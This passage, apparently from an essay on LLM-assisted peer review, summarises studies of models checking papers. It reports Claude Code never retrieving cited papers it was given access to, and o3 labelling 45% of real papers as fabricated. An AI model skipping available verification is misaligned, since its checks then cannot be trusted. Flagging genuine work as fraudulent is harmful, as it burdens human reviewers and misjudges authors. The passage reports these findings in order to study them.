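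Both studies found that a check is more reliable when the system forces it to run. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code access to the cited papers, but it never retrieved any of them. The main model that Nguyen and Bagci tested left as many planted errors when offered their tool as it did without the tool, but it corrected all of them when the tool ran automatically after each edit.

These checks can't confirm that a number means what the sentence claims. Nguyen and Bagci give the example of a sentence that prints 14 as the number of data series but refers to only 12 distinct ones. The program also counts 14, so the number passes. Invented raw data would pass too, so somebody also has to establish where the data came from.

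After the checks, a reviewer still has to judge whether the work is new, whether it matters, and whether the experiments are adequate for the conclusion. Zubeldia and colleagues left these questions out because they generally lack a clear right answer. Models also do worst on them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) finds that its model overrated rejected papers mainly when people had objected to the contribution rather than the execution. One well-written paper scored 77, although human reviewers had called its method close to a trivial combination of existing ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models reviewed 300 ICLR papers, and none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters.

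A panel can settle the checkable claims and pass the rest to a person, with the models' criticisms as advice. Its decision rule also has to take individual objections into account, since an average score can hide them. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no paper with an integrity concern be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrules the concern. With their own models, this rule would have created a lot of extra work for senior reviewers, because o3 labelled 45% of the real papers as fabricated. A failed check of a particular number or citation is a better reason to escalate than a general suspicion, because a person can quickly see whether the objection is right.
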